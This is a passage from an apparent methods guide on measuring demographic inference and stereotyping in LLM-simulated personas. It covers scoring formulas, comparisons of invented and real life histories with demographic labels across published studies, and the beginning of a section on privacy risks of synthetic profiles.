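1. Record the true attribute for each profile and keep it away from the guesser. If the team drew its people from census tables, it has this already. A person whom a model invented from personality scores has no ethnicity until someone assigns one, so the test can show only what readers would assume.

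2. Ask a model to guess. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) includes a suitable prompt, which tells the model that it is an expert investigator playing a guessing game, and asks it to reason step by step before giving its three best guesses. It is more useful to ask for a probability for every option. The team should use the model that will answer as the persona, along with the strongest model available, and count refusals separately from wrong guesses.

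3. Compare the guesses with the base rate in the batch.

4. Remove or swap one field at a time and repeat the guess, to find out which details give the group away.

5. Put the real task's questions to the original and edited profiles, and see whether the answers change.

The comparison with the base rate is easy to neglect. In the study of real conversations, Neplenbroek and colleagues asked Kimi K2.6, a large recent model, to guess each user's demographics. It scored 68.4 out of 100 for ethnicity. Random guessing would have scored 25, but always naming the largest group would have scored 73.2. Kimi beat that strategy for only two of the seven attributes, gender and English proficiency. Probes need the same check. The probe in the earlier experiment classified Gemma's user as a child 99.8% of the time after conversations full of cues associated with children, but it did so 100% of the time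 after neutral conversations.

With a small group, the percentage of correct guesses is a poor measure, because a guesser who never names a group that makes up 10% of the batch is right 90% of the time. A score based on probabilities avoids this:

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 \frac{q_i}{b_i}$$

Here *n* is the number of profiles, *qᵢ* is the probability that the guesser gave to person *i*'s true group, and *bᵢ* is that group's share of the batch. If the guesser puts the bookkeeper's chance of being Hispanic at 62.5%, compared with a base rate of 10%, she adds 2.6 to the sum. A non-Hispanic person with the same three details subtracts 1.3, because the guesser gave their true group a probability of only 37.5%, compared with a base rate of 90%. An average above zero means that the profiles still signal the group. Profiles that average zero or less can still lead to stereotyping, because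 a model that confidently assumes the wrong group can answer stereotypically.

Removing one field at a time can miss a leak. In the worked example, the probability falls from 62.5% to 36% without the languages, to 45% without the choir and to 40% without the construction jobs, none of which is close to 10%. If the profile also said that the bookkeeper had attended a parish school, deleting the choir might not change a guess about her religion, because the school would still reveal it. The team should also try removing related details together.

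Replacing a detail that signals a demographic group is usually better than deleting it, because a shorter profile leaves the model more to invent. The replacement should keep whatever matters for the task. "Sings in a community choir" keeps a weekly hobby with other people but is a weaker sign of religion. "Following your father's jobs" keeps the unsettled childhood without mentioning construction sites.

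Any edit may change the answers a little, so the last step needs a comparison with an edit unrelated to ethnicity. The team could replace the detective novels with science fiction, a change that should be almost unrelated to ethnicity, and measure how much that changes what the bookkeeper does with her tax refund. The step also needs enough answers. If she saves the money in 60 of 100 answers with the church choir and 50 of 100 with the community choir, the difference could easily be due to chance, because its standard error is about 7 percentage points. With 1,000 answers for each version, the standard error would be about 2 points, and the same difference would be convincing.

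Even a convincing difference in answers doesn't prove that the model is stereotyping. A churchgoer might give part of a refund to the church, and a model that gives this answer is using a fact stated in the profile. Stereotyping is a more plausible explanation if mentioning the choir also changes answers unrelated to religion, such as how well she understands a tax form. Checking whether such an answer exaggerates a real group difference requires the human data discussed in the next section.

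If a detail causes trouble, editing the profile is probably safer than telling the model to ignore it. Yan and colleagues found that instructing models to ignore demographics sometimes increased stereotyping. Removing the internal signal for a group worked as well or better, but it requires access to the model's internals, and in some models, removing one attribute's influence disturbed another's. The budgeting team can drop the church choir, which has little to do with the app. The two languages are harder to drop if the team wants to know whether users would prefer the app in Spanish.

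## Measuring stereotyping in the answers

To find out whether a model exaggerates real group differences, a team has to compare many personas with real people on both the gaps between groups' answers and the variety of answers within each group.

### A worked example

Four people in group A and four in group B rate a statement from 1 to 5. A model then rates it as personas from the same two groups.

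| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| Model | 2, 2, 3, 3 | 4, 4, 5, 5 |

The human groups average 3 and 3.5, while the model's average 2.5 and 4.5, so the gap has grown from 0.5 to 2. A single number can combine this gap with the spread inside each group. It is the share of the variance that group membership explains, written η² (eta-squared):

$$\eta^2 = \frac{\sum_g n_g(\bar{x}_g - \bar{x})^2}{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2}$$

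Here *n*₍g₎ is the size of group *g*, *x̄*₍g₎ is its average, and *x̄* is the average of all the answers. For the people, each group's average is 0.25 from the overall average of 3.25, so the numerator is 8 × 0.25², or 0.5. The denominator, the sum of the eight answers' squared distances from 3.25, is 15.5, so group membership explains about 3% of the variance. For the model, the numerator is 8 and the denominator is 10, which gives 80%.

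In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) subtract the human share from the model's and call the result a stereotyping index, which is 0.77 here. The index is useful because it compares the model with real people, but it can't show why the model's share is too high. If the model had answered 3, 3, 3, 3 for group A and 3, 3, 4, 4 for group B, the group averages would match the human ones, yet membership would explain 33% of the variance. The model would have flattened the variation within groups without exaggerating the gap between them, so a team should report the gap and the spread as well.

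The index also ignores which group agrees more. If the model's two groups swapped answers, the share would still be 80%, even though the wrong group would now agree more. This is a serious omission because GPT-6-sol often reversed real differences between Korean groups.

Small samples also inflate the share. With *k* groups and *N* answers, membership explains (*k* − 1)/(*N* − 1) of the variance on average even if the groups don't differ. That is 14% in the example and 6% for seven groups and 100 answers. Chen and colleagues calculated the human share from full survey data but had models answer for only about 100 respondents per question, so chance may account for part of their smaller gaps. Chance can't account for the largest, where political views explained about 1.5% of the variance in people's answers and up to 67% in a model's. Using equally large samples of people and personas would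 avoid the problem.

Eta-squared treats answers as numbers, which makes no sense for a question such as which party someone supports. Chen and colleagues therefore also report Cramér's V, which measures the association between group and answer on a scale from 0 to 1 and ignores any order among the answers. In the example, it is 0.5 for the people and 1 for the model, whose groups have no answer in common. The weakness of Cramér's V is that it treats a 4 and a 5 as being as different as a 1 and a 5.

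If ratings of 4 and 5 count as agreement, half of each human group agrees, but in the model's answers no one in group A agrees and everyone in group B does. A company that relied on those answers could design a product for a division that doesn't exist. Chen and colleagues call this kind of result a spurious split, which they define as a gap of at least 25 percentage points in the model's answers where the human gap is 10 points or less.

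### Variety within groups and separation between them

The most direct measure of flattening is the average distance between the answers of two members of the same group:

$$D = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j} d(x_i, x_j)$$

For ratings, *d* can be the difference in points. The average distance is 2.33 in human group A and 1.67 in human group B, but 0.67 in each of the model's groups. For free text, researchers usually convert each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measure the distance between embeddings.

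*Mitigating Identity Essentialism in LLM Agents with Longitudinal Life Trajectories* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measures variety in multiple-choice answers as the probability that two members of a group answer differently. It averages this probability over all groups before comparing the model with people, so too much variety in one group can offset too little in another. Comparing each group separately is safer, because models flattened Hispanic personas much more than White ones in the self-descriptions discussed earlier.

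Free-text answers can also seem more varied than the opinions they express, especially when personas have life histories. Wang and colleagues note that in the 2023 experiments, the crowdworkers' descriptions scored high on one measure of coverage partly because the answers repeated details from the descriptions. A hundred bookkeepers could likewise hold the same opinion about taxes and each mention a different hobby. To catch this, a team can also convert each answer into a position on a five-point scale and measure how much the positions vary.

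The silhouette score measures how clearly the groups separate. For respondent *i*, let *a* be the average distance to the other members of the same group and *b* the average distance to the members of the nearest other group:

$$s(i) = \frac{b(i) - a(i)}{\max\{a(i), b(i)\}}$$

The score is the average of *s* over all respondents. A score near 1 means compact, well-separated groups, a score near 0 means overlapping groups, and a negative score means that many people are closer to another group than to their own. The score is −0.16 for the people in the example and 0.64 for the model.

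Researchers normally calculate the score from a whole questionnaire. When Wang, Zhou and colleagues divided 2,000 respondents to the World Values Survey into three socioeconomic groups, the respondents scored −0.02 and personas built from their demographic profiles scored 0.19. They caution that the score alone doesn't measure the quality of a simulation.

### Why variety alone is no success

Suppose a model answered every question by rolling a five-sided die. The last column shows what its scores would be in a large sample.

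| Measure | People | Model | Random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between group averages | 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| Variance explained by group | 3% | 80% | 0% |
| Average distance within groups | 2.0 | 0.67 | 1.6 |
| Silhouette score | −0.16 | 0.64 | 0 |

The die is closer to the people than the model is on every measure, although its answers are unrelated to any person. Measures of free text can mislead in the same way. At a high temperature, GPT-4 wrote nonsense that reached the human level on one of Wang and colleagues' four measures of variety, because it was full of unusual phrases.

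Matching the human answers to each question is a stricter test, but random answers can pass that too. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, created respondents by drawing each answer independently from the real answers to that question. Every question then had roughly the right distribution, but the respondents combined opinions in ways that real people rarely do. A common check on correlations did not detect this because it compares the overall answers of different groups, which don't depend on who within a group gave which answer. The random respondents scored 0.994 on this check, and two halves of the human data scored 0.995.

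Their alternative compares whole respondents. For each real person, it finds the simulated respondent with the most similar answers to all 100 questions and records the distance. The respondent coverage gap is the 95th percentile of these distances, divided by the same figure for real people and their nearest real neighbours:

$$\text{RCG} = \frac{d^{95}_{\text{human}\to\text{simulated}}}{d^{95}_{\text{human}\to\text{human}}}$$

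A second sample of real people scores about 1, and the random respondents scored 1.16 on one of two American surveys. Reversing the search to find the nearest real person for each simulated one shows what kind of error a model makes. If these distances are unusually large, the model has produced implausible people. If they are small but the coverage gap is above 1, its personas are too concentrated around typical people and leave out the rest.

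The two samples must be the same size, because a large enough sample of random respondents will include someone similar to each real person. With 10,000 random respondents for every 100 real people, the coverage gap fell to 1.00.

Accuracy measures can miss a lack of variety. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) compares language models with a predictor that gives everyone the average human answer to each question. This predictor can have a fairly low error even though its answers don't vary from person to person. A team therefore needs to measure both accuracy and variety. It can also shuffle the finished answers among the personas, a baseline that *Shachi* (2025), a framework for simulations with many agents, uses to test for caricature. Shuffling keeps the variety but breaks the link between persona and answer, so a good simulation should match people better before the shuffle than after it.

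### Words that mark a group

Free text can contain stereotypes that no rating scale would record. The marked words mentioned earlier come from Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023), in *Marked Personas*. Linguists call a group marked if writers tend to name it and unmarked if readers assume it by default. The method compares texts about the two and looks for words that are significantly more common in the first:

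$$z_w = \frac{\log \text{odds}_1(w) - \log \text{odds}_2(w)}{\sqrt{1/c_1(w) + 1/c_2(w)}}$$

Here *c* is the number of times word *w* appears in a set of texts, and the word's odds are *c* divided by the number of all other words. The full method also adjusts the counts using the word's frequency in the rest of the collection, which stops rare words from looking important. A word is marked if *z* is above 1.96.

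Suppose "heritage" appears 30 times in 10,000 words from Hispanic personas and five times in the same number from White personas. Without the adjustment, *z* is 3.7, so the word is marked. If the counts were three and one, *z* would be about 1. To be marked for Hispanic women, a word has to pass this test against both White personas and men.

The method can find flattering stereotypes, such as "resilience" for Black women, that a search for insults would miss. Fixed lists of stereotypes are less reliable. On a list of stereotypes about Black people, GPT-3.5's White personas scored higher than its Black ones, because the model described White people as tall and athletic too.

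But a marked word may reflect a real difference, and real people also use marked words to describe themselves. Cheng and colleagues had comparison texts written by people only for Black and White Americans, so for other groups they could show that the model's descriptions differed, but not that the differences were exaggerated. The researcher must also choose the default group in advance.

The number of marked words depends on the amount of text. If a word appears three times in one group's answers and once in another's, the difference isn't significant, but with ten times as much text the counts would be about 30 and ten, giving a *z* of 3. A prompt that makes a model write longer answers can therefore look more stereotyped for that reason alone. Personas also repeat details from their life histories. If more of the Hispanic profiles mention a choir, "choir" may become a marked word even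 if the answering model doesn't stereotype. Lutz and colleagues removed demographic terms that the model had copied from the prompt, and a team testing life histories should do the same with copied details. Lutz and colleagues also warn against interpreting counts of marked words without reading the texts.

### Caricature

*CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) defines caricature as an answer that exaggerates what distinguishes a persona and neglects the topic. In one example, GPT-4 was asked to comment on computers and electronics as a nonbinary person, and its answers focused on identity.

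The measure has two parts. Individuation is how accurately a classifier can tell the persona's answers from those of an unspecified "person" writing about the same topic, where 0.5 is chance. If it can't tell them apart, there is no caricature. Otherwise, the next step is to measure exaggeration, using the persona's texts on no particular topic and the unspecified person's texts on the topic. The words that distinguish these two sets define an axis *V* from topic to persona, and the score shows how far along it the answers lie:

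$$E = \frac{\cos(S_{\text{persona, topic}}, V) - \cos(S_{\text{topic}}, V)}{\cos(S_{\text{persona}}, V) - \cos(S_{\text{topic}}, V)}$$

Each *S* is a set of texts, and the cosine measures how closely their embeddings align with the axis. If the average cosine is 0.1 for the unspecified person, 0.5 for the persona with no topic and 0.3 for the answers under test, *E* is 0.5. A score of 0 means the persona writes about the topic as an unspecified person would, and 1 means it writes as it would with no topic.

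In simulated interviews, individuation was above 0.95 for every persona, so it couldn't show which were the worst caricatures. Exaggeration varied more, but it can miss stereotypes. The "woman" persona scored low on exaggeration, even though texts written as a woman included delight at a new vacuum cleaner. The method also uses no human answers, so it can't measure how much a group's real comments differ from other people's.

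It could also be unfair to life histories. If the bookkeeper explains that she would save her refund because of her mother's stroke, her answer moves towards the persona end of the axis, even though the answer is individual and relevant. A better comparison would build the axis from the labelled persona and use that axis in every condition. The score would then measure how closely an answer resembles what the model writes when it is told only that someone is a Hispanic woman.

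### A fair test

To test whether life histories reduce stereotyping, a team should prompt models with the same invented people under four conditions: a label only, a life history only, both, and neither. The team can pad the shorter prompts with neutral text, such as a description of the survey, so that all the prompts are the same length. Without the condition that combines both, the team can't tell whether any improvement comes from adding the history or removing the label.

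The profiles in each demographic group need the same mix of education and income as the survey respondents they will be compared with. If the Hispanic profiles are poorer than the Hispanic respondents, the model might answer correctly for the profiles and still appear to exaggerate a difference between groups.

*From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026), which simulates attitudes to retirement, raises a related problem. When a prompt omits a detail, the model's assumptions about that detail can change with the rest of the text. For example, the word "Hispanic" may lead a model to assume a lower income. Adding a condition that combines the label with a stated income would show how much of the label's effect comes from that assumption.

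Mismatched histories are a useful control. Wang, Zhou and colleagues gave each persona five life events from other people, in the same format as its own. For unlabelled profiles, a team could shuffle the histories among the recorded groups. The shuffled histories would be just as varied, so they should produce about as much variety in the answers, but they couldn't reproduce real differences between groups. The correct histories therefore have to match the size and direction of those differences better than the shuffled ones do. This test only works if the survey includes some questions on which the groups differ.

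The team should run the whole test on every combination of several generators and several answering models, because even a thousand answers from one pair are evidence about only that pair. The team should also count refusals and unreadable answers in each condition. Llama-3.1-8B gave invalid responses 85% of the time in one of Chen and colleagues' tests, and the few answers left after such losses may not be typical.

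### What would support or refute the claim

Suppose ethnicity explains 6% of the variance in people's answers. The table gives four possible results for the models.

| Label only | History only | Both | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 8% | 29% | Leaving out the label reduces stereotyping |
| 30% | 8% | 9% | The history reduces stereotyping even with the label present |
| 30% | 28% | 31% | The history signals ethnicity about as strongly as the label |
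| 30% | 0% | 12% | The history alone erases a real difference |

The first two results would support the weaker claim that life histories produce less stereotyping than labels, provided that the variety within groups also moved closer to the human level and the answers matched people's at least as well. Only the first gives a reason to remove labels, because with the second a team could keep the label and add a history. The third would refute the claim if it recurred across most combinations of models. The fourth would mean that one error had replaced another, and a team that checked only for exaggeration would mistake it for success.

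The team should repeat the analysis with answers grouped by social class, because a profile could reduce ethnic stereotyping while increasing class stereotyping.

The stronger claim is that a life history guides behaviour without any demographic stereotyping. To support it, the team would have to decide beforehand how much excess over people is negligible, perhaps 2 percentage points of variance, and then collect enough answers to rule out anything larger. Finding no significant difference from people isn't enough, because a small test could miss a large difference. A single excess above the limit would refute the claim if other researchers could reproduce it.

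## What comparisons of life histories with labels have found

Researchers have run only parts of the four-way test just described. Most gave the model demographic labels in every condition and added a life history in some. This design can show whether a history improves a labelled persona, but not whether it can replace the label. The histories also differ, since some record the lives of real people and others were invented by a model.

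### Real events added to a demographic profile

Wang, Zhou and colleagues attribute stereotyped answers to identity essentialism, the tendency to treat a social category as if its members all shared a fixed nature. In their first test, described earlier, labelled personas had a silhouette score of 0.19 and real respondents to the World Values Survey had a score of −0.02. This gap is less surprising than it sounds, because they sorted people by class, income, education and household finances, all of which the prompt stated. The test shows a fault in labelled personas, but the researchers didn't repeat it with life histories, so it doesn't show that histories fix the fault.

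Their main experiment did include life histories. It used Understanding Society, a British survey that has questioned the same people about once a year since 2009. The researchers picked 100 of the 14,104 respondents who had taken part in all fifteen rounds and had three small models answer as them. Apart from a baseline with no persona, nearly every condition included a demographic profile covering age, education, work, religion and family background, among other things. Some conditions added "life events", which were the person's answers to other survey questions, reworded as statements. Some of these concerned illness, job changes or caring for a relative, but others were minor, such as whether the person could afford to have friends round for a drink once a month.

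The researchers measured flattening with the probability, described earlier, that two members of a group answer a question differently. The table gives the average difference between people and personas, so lower is better. Each figure is an average over three samples of 100 respondents.

| Persona context | Llama-3.1-8B | Ministral-3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.552 | 0.561 | 0.551 |
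| Demographic profile | 0.376 | 0.346 | 0.313 |
| Model-written backstory based on the profile | 0.345 | 0.303 | 0.304 |
| Profile and five events from other people | 0.341 | 0.307 | 0.287 |
| Profile and five relevant events from the person's own past | 0.308 | 0.273 | 0.248 |
| LifeMem | 0.280 | 0.207 | 0.228 |

With no persona and no randomness in sampling, a model gives the same answer for everyone, so the first row reflects only the variety among people. Two members of the same group disagreed about 55% of the time. If the other differences are due entirely to missing variety, personas with only a profile had about 30 to 45% of human variety.

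LifeMem, the researchers' own method, raised that to between 50 and 65%. It retrieves five relevant events for each question and trains a small add-on to the model for each person, using their earlier answers. This takes years of data on a real person, which an invented profile doesn't have.

Telling the models not to stereotype was no substitute for giving them life histories. When an added instruction told them not to assume that one demographic attribute determines another, the difference from people grew to 0.401 in Llama and 0.381 in Ministral, and hardly changed in Qwen.

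### Why strangers' events help

The researchers drew the control events at random from the other simulated respondents. Although these events had happened to other people, they produced 40 to 53% of the improvement that the person's own relevant events did. In the first of the three samples, the figure was 55 to 63%.

Strangers' events did even better on the match between simulated and real answers, achieving over 80% of the improvement. That match was measured by KL divergence, which adds a very large penalty when real people choose an option that no persona chooses. Any detail, true or false, that makes personas answer differently from one another can remove some of those penalties.

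About half of the gain in variety therefore doesn't depend on knowing the person. It may come from any detail that breaks up uniform answers, or from what a few facts about British people convey about life in Britain. An invented history could presumably provide this half too, but that variety would be unrelated to the person. Wang, Zhou and colleagues didn't measure whether life events made the differences between groups more accurate.

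The model-written backstory is the closest thing in this experiment to a synthetic life history. Each model expanded the demographic profile into a story that had to include every fact from the profile. The story did about as well as strangers' events in Llama and Ministral, but in Qwen it barely improved on the profile. Because the story kept all the labels, this result doesn't show what would happen without them.

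### Invented backstories and survey answers

Two related Berkeley studies compared invented backstories with labels on a larger scale. For *Anthology* (2024), Moon and colleagues used base models to write about 10,000 life stories in response to prompts like "Tell me about yourself". They estimated each narrator's demographics, matched the stories to real participants in three Pew Research Center surveys, and added the participant's own labels to the story, so each persona had both a history and labels.

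For the *Anamnesis* platform, Yu and colleagues repeated the experiment with longer stories and a smaller model. Their personas apparently answered from the backstory alone, and the researchers matched the personas to survey participants afterwards. This design comes closest to replacing labels with an invented history.

Both studies measured how far the simulated answers would have to move to match the distribution of real ones, so zero is a perfect match. Two random halves of the real participants differed by 0.06 to 0.09. Each study had two label-only prompts, one written as a short biography and the other as a list of questions and answers, and the table shows whichever did better.

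| Model | Persona context | Food and medicine | Politics | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | Labels | 0.238 | 0.348 | 0.296 |
| Llama-3-70B | Labels and backstory | 0.227 | 0.313 | 0.288 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | Labels | 0.260 | 0.359 | 0.237 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | Labels and backstory | 0.247 | 0.392 | 0.320 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Labels | 0.235 | 0.346 | 0.180 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Backstory alone | 0.147 | 0.218 | 0.139 |

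In the 2024 study, adding a backstory reduced the distance by 3 to 10% with Llama but increased it on two of the three surveys with Mixtral. The improvements of up to 18% and 27% mentioned in the abstract come from a different comparison. In the results, they are the improvements of well-matched backstories over randomly matched ones.

Random matching paired one person's labels with a life story about someone else. With Llama, this gave a distance of 0.270 on the food and medicine survey, worse than either label-only prompt, whereas strangers' events helped in the British experiment. A likely reason for the difference is that a whole story can contradict the labels, for example by describing a retired man when the labels are for a 25-year-old woman, while five survey answers rarely do.

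Moon and colleagues also tried writing each story to fit a participant's labels, which is one way to produce profiles for a known sample. These stories did worse than labels alone on all three surveys with Llama, but better on two with Mixtral.

The backstories didn't make the match more equal across racial groups either. On the food and medicine survey with Llama, they improved the match for every racial and age group, but the distance was 0.078 greater for other racial groups than for White participants. With the two label prompts, that gap was 0.072 and 0.073.

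The results for backstories alone are considerably better. Yu and colleagues reduced the distance by 23 to 37%, which is good evidence that invented histories without labels can reproduce a population's answers better than labels do. This doesn't show whether they reduce stereotyping, because errors in different groups can cancel out. In the invented example near the start, a model turned a gap of 10 percentage points between two groups into one of 85. If the groups are the same size, overall support still looks very similar, at 55% among the people and 52.5% in the model.

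The matching could favour stereotypes. A model reads each backstory and estimates how likely the persona is to be Hispanic, so the stories chosen to represent Hispanic participants may be those that best fit the model's associations with Hispanic lives. Yu and colleagues warn that these estimates may reflect stereotypes and that the answering models may still produce caricatures.

### Differences between Democrats and Republicans

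Political surveys provide a more direct test, because researchers know how far apart the two parties' supporters really are. In *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas*, Kang, Moon and colleagues (2025) asked whether personas answer as members of a group do or as outsiders think they do. They had base models write backstories in the form of long interviews, then matched these backstories to survey participants as in the 2024 study. In one test, the personas rated Democrats and Republicans on traits such as morality and intelligence.

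Real supporters of the two parties differed by about 1.6 points in these ratings. Labelled personas differed by at most 0.7 points across five base models and three ways of writing the labels, while personas with the new backstories differed by 0.7 to 1.3 points. The labels understated the division, and the backstories made the groups more different and more accurate. A team that treated any reduction in group differences as progress would have wrongly preferred the labels.

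On other questions, labels produced exaggerated results. Partisans tend to overestimate how extreme the other side's views are, and among real Republicans the overestimate was 1.18 points. Among Republicans simulated with Qwen2.5-72B, it was 4.50 points when the labels were given as questions and answers, and 1.06 with a backstory. But it was only 0.73 when the same labels were written as a short biography, so part of the exaggeration came from the format.

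Those results all come from base models. Kang and colleagues also gave backstories to GPT-4o, an instruction-tuned model, using a method in which simulated experts first comment on the person. The gaps between parties were close to the human ones, at 1.26 and 1.49 points. But dividing each gap by its reported effect size shows that ratings within the parties varied only about half as much as real people's, so backstories didn't prevent flattening in this model. The study didn't test GPT-4o personas with labels alone, so it doesn't show whether backstories reduced the flattening.

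In a follow-up on behaviour, *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans*, Moon, Kang and colleagues (2026) had personas play two games with a member of their own party or the other one. In the dictator game, a player divides a sum of money with someone else. In the trust game, a player sends money that triples on the way, and the recipient decides how much to return. The researchers measured how much more generous players were towards their own side.

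They tested three base models against four sets of human results, separately for each party, which made 24 comparisons. In 21 of them, personas with both labels and a backstory came closer to the human figure than any of three label-only prompts did. The three exceptions all involved the smallest model, Mistral-Small.

In one of the dictator games, labels produced a large difference between the parties that didn't exist among real people. Real Democrats and Republicans favoured their own side almost equally, by 0.66 and 0.65. Qwen-2.5-72B gave 1.66 for Democrats and 0.26 for Republicans with labels in question-and-answer form, and 0.72 and 0.73 with backstories.

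This is some of the best evidence that an invented history can correct an exaggerated group difference. But the labels stayed in the prompt, so it supports adding a history and gives no reason to remove the label. It also covers only political party, and the main results don't include margins of error or show how much behaviour varied within each party.

### Interviews with real people

Another comparison uses real people's life histories and a recent tuned model. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewer spoke to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, following the script of the American Voices Project, which asks people for their life stories and views on current issues. The participants also answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and took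 it again two weeks later. The researchers have since rerun the simulations with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

In the interview condition, the transcript replaced the labels, although people can easily mention their age, race or politics in two hours of conversation. The survey condition gave the model the person's answers to other questions. The last column shows the gap, in percentage points, between the ideological groups that the model predicted best and worst.

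| Persona context | Accuracy | Gap by ideology |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic labels | 60.4% | 7.9 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 6.9 |
| Survey answers | 69.3% | 4.5 |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 5.2 |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% | 5.2 |

Interviews made the model much more accurate but not clearly fairer. The small reduction in the gap by ideology could be due to chance, and the gap by race grew by 1.8 points. Adding survey answers narrowed the gap by ideology to the level of people's own consistency. The gaps by education and income also narrowed, but the gap by religious attendance grew from 2.7 to 3.9 points.

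Park and colleagues also tested for stereotyping directly, because a model can be less accurate about a group without stereotyping it. They checked whether simulated answers agreed more with the real person's answers or with what the model predicted from age, gender, race, ideology and party. When the model had only a short paragraph participants had written about themselves, its answers agreed more with the demographic prediction, by 15.6 points. When it had the interview and survey answers together, its answers agreed more with the person's, by 3.6 points.

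Other measures moved the same way. The average correlation between attitudes and ideology was 0.57 with labels and 0.38 with the interview and survey answers, compared with 0.26 among the people themselves. The spread of answers rose from 70% to 87% of the human level. Rich personal information reduced both exaggeration and flattening in a current model but eliminated neither.

It is less certain how much of this is due to the life histories. Across eight such distortions, interviews alone closed a median of 42% of the gap between labelled personas and people. Survey answers alone closed 40%, although they contain no life story. The researchers added the combined condition and the distortion measures after registering their study plans, so these results are somewhat less secure than the original accuracy comparison.

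Besides biography, the interviews also contained direct answers to about one in ten of the scored questions and a basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten. A profile limited to schooling, events, money and tastes would contain fewer such answers.

The short self-written paragraphs covered the person's background, personality and demographics, much as a brief life-history profile might, but their accuracy was only 59.7%, compared with 59.3% for giving everyone the sample's most common answer. Other compact profiles may predict opinions just as poorly, including the bookkeeper's four sentences, even if those are enough to find problems with a budgeting app.

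However, a useful profile may not need to be as long as an interview. When the researchers removed 80% of the transcript at random, leaving about 1,300 words on average, accuracy fell only to 67.1%. Bullet-point summaries scored 68.7%, so most of the benefit came from the facts rather than the person's way of speaking.

### The case for real histories

Park and colleagues argue that interviews capture the particular circumstances and constraints that shape how someone thinks. People can emphasise what they think is most important in an interview, whereas a questionnaire's designer decides that in advance. An answer can also connect facts that a form would record separately. For example, the bookkeeper might explain her reduced hours, small savings and unfinished certificate in one story about her family.

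Wang, Zhou and colleagues add that variety among personas should come from experience. More random sampling can make personas disagree, but nothing in their lives explains why. An invented event provides an explanation, but it may be the wrong event for someone in that position. Researchers can also check a simulation based on a real history against the person it describes, which they can't do for an invented persona.

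The objections to using real interviews are mostly practical. Park and colleagues paid each participant $60 for the interview and first round of surveys, and they recommend collecting such data only when many future simulations will use it and it is relevant to the questions. Interviews also carry privacy risks that restrict who can use them.

Social media posts are a cheaper source of life histories. *SYNTHIA* (Rahimzadeh, Moosavi Monazzah and colleagues, 2025) used a model to turn the public posts of about 3,000 users of the social network Bluesky into first-person life stories, then compared these personas with the 2024 Berkeley backstories on two Pew surveys. The average distance from real answers was almost identical on one survey, at about 0.35. On the other, it was 0.38 for the SYNTHIA personas and 0.43 for the Berkeley backstories. The SYNTHIA personas also had a smaller difference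 between the most and least accurately simulated groups in four of five demographic categories, including gender, where it was 0.17 compared with 0.22.

Those are modest gains, and the study included no personas with labels alone. The life stories are also not entirely real. The posts supported only about 75% of the claims in a story even when the model had more than 200 posts to work from, and 58% when it had fewer than 20.

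Rahimzadeh and colleagues think their personas did better partly because they contain fewer contradictions. A model checking for inconsistencies flagged at least one in 63% of the Berkeley backstories, 18% of the Bluesky ones and 4% of a human-written set. Kang and colleagues also found that having a second model reject inconsistent answers while backstories were being written reduced the distance from real answers by 41% for Democrats and 54% for Republicans.

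But a consistency check can introduce stereotypes. Rahimzadeh and colleagues describe as a contradiction a person from a wealthy family whose immigrant parents need help with living expenses. Such a person could exist, since families lose money and some wealthy people are immigrants. A filter that rejects these stories would remove the unusual combinations that make a set of personas less stereotypical. It would be safer to reject only impossible combinations, such as two different birthplaces.

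Having people write the personas doesn't guarantee a good simulation either. Those personas had the fewest contradictions, but their answers to the survey about AI were the furthest from real ones, at 0.58.

### When more detail doesn't help

Several results suggest that adding detail to a persona can be useless or harmful. As described above, the Korean life narratives didn't improve on labels, and the model-written details made simulated elections drift to the left. Even Park and colleagues' long interviews didn't help predict how people play games with real money. The average error was 0.27 with labels and 0.29 with interviews and surveys, compared with 0.28 from predicting that everyone would make the average choice.

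Demographic labels can fail to improve on using no persona. Morocho, Cima and Fagni tested two open chat models on more than 70,000 answers from American participants in the World Values Survey. Personas with several demographic attributes did not clearly improve the overall match with people's answers, and in many cases they made it significantly worse. The match barely changed on most questions, and much of the decline came from a few questions and some underrepresented groups.

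This result doesn't count against life histories, because the personas had none. But it means that beating labels can be a low standard, so a comparison should also include a condition with no persona. In the British experiment, profiles did much better than no persona on variety within groups, but the no-persona condition gave everyone the same answer, which is about the worst possible result on that measure.

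### The comparison still missing

None of these studies tested whether replacing labels with an invented life history reduces stereotyping. Yu and colleagues apparently removed the labels but measured only the overall match with survey answers. Moon, Kang and colleagues measured differences between groups but kept the labels. Park and colleagues tested for stereotyping directly, but their histories came from real people, and the clearest results also required survey answers.

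The studies of invented histories that measured group differences also focused mainly on political party. Party may be an unusually easy case, because a life story can state someone's politics outright and the survey questions are about politics. None of these comparisons measured whether invented histories reduce exaggerated differences between ethnic groups or between social classes. A life history reveals class more readily than a short list of labels does.

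A first attempt might need few new simulations, because Yu and colleagues have already had their personas answer the Pew surveys from their backstories and matched them to real participants with known demographics. They could calculate how much of the variance in answers ethnicity or income explains among the real participants, the labelled personas and the personas with backstories. To check whether the matching had selected stereotypical stories, they could repeat the calculation with personas assigned to a group before a model wrote their histories.

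## Judging whether a synthetic profile exposes a real person

The bookkeeper's profile exposes nobody, because she doesn't exist. If a team had copied the same four sentences from an interview with a real woman, a colleague might recognise her from the night school, the dental clinic and the mother's stroke. A reader can't tell from the text alone whether a profile was invented or copied, so judging the privacy risk starts with finding out where the facts came from.

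### Five sources of facts

The table runs from the lowest risk to the highest.

| Source of the facts | How the profile could expose someone |
|---|---|
| A person or a model invented them | They match a real person by chance, or the model repeats something it memorised in training |
| A program drew them from aggregate tables | As above, or a table has a cell so small that it describes one person |
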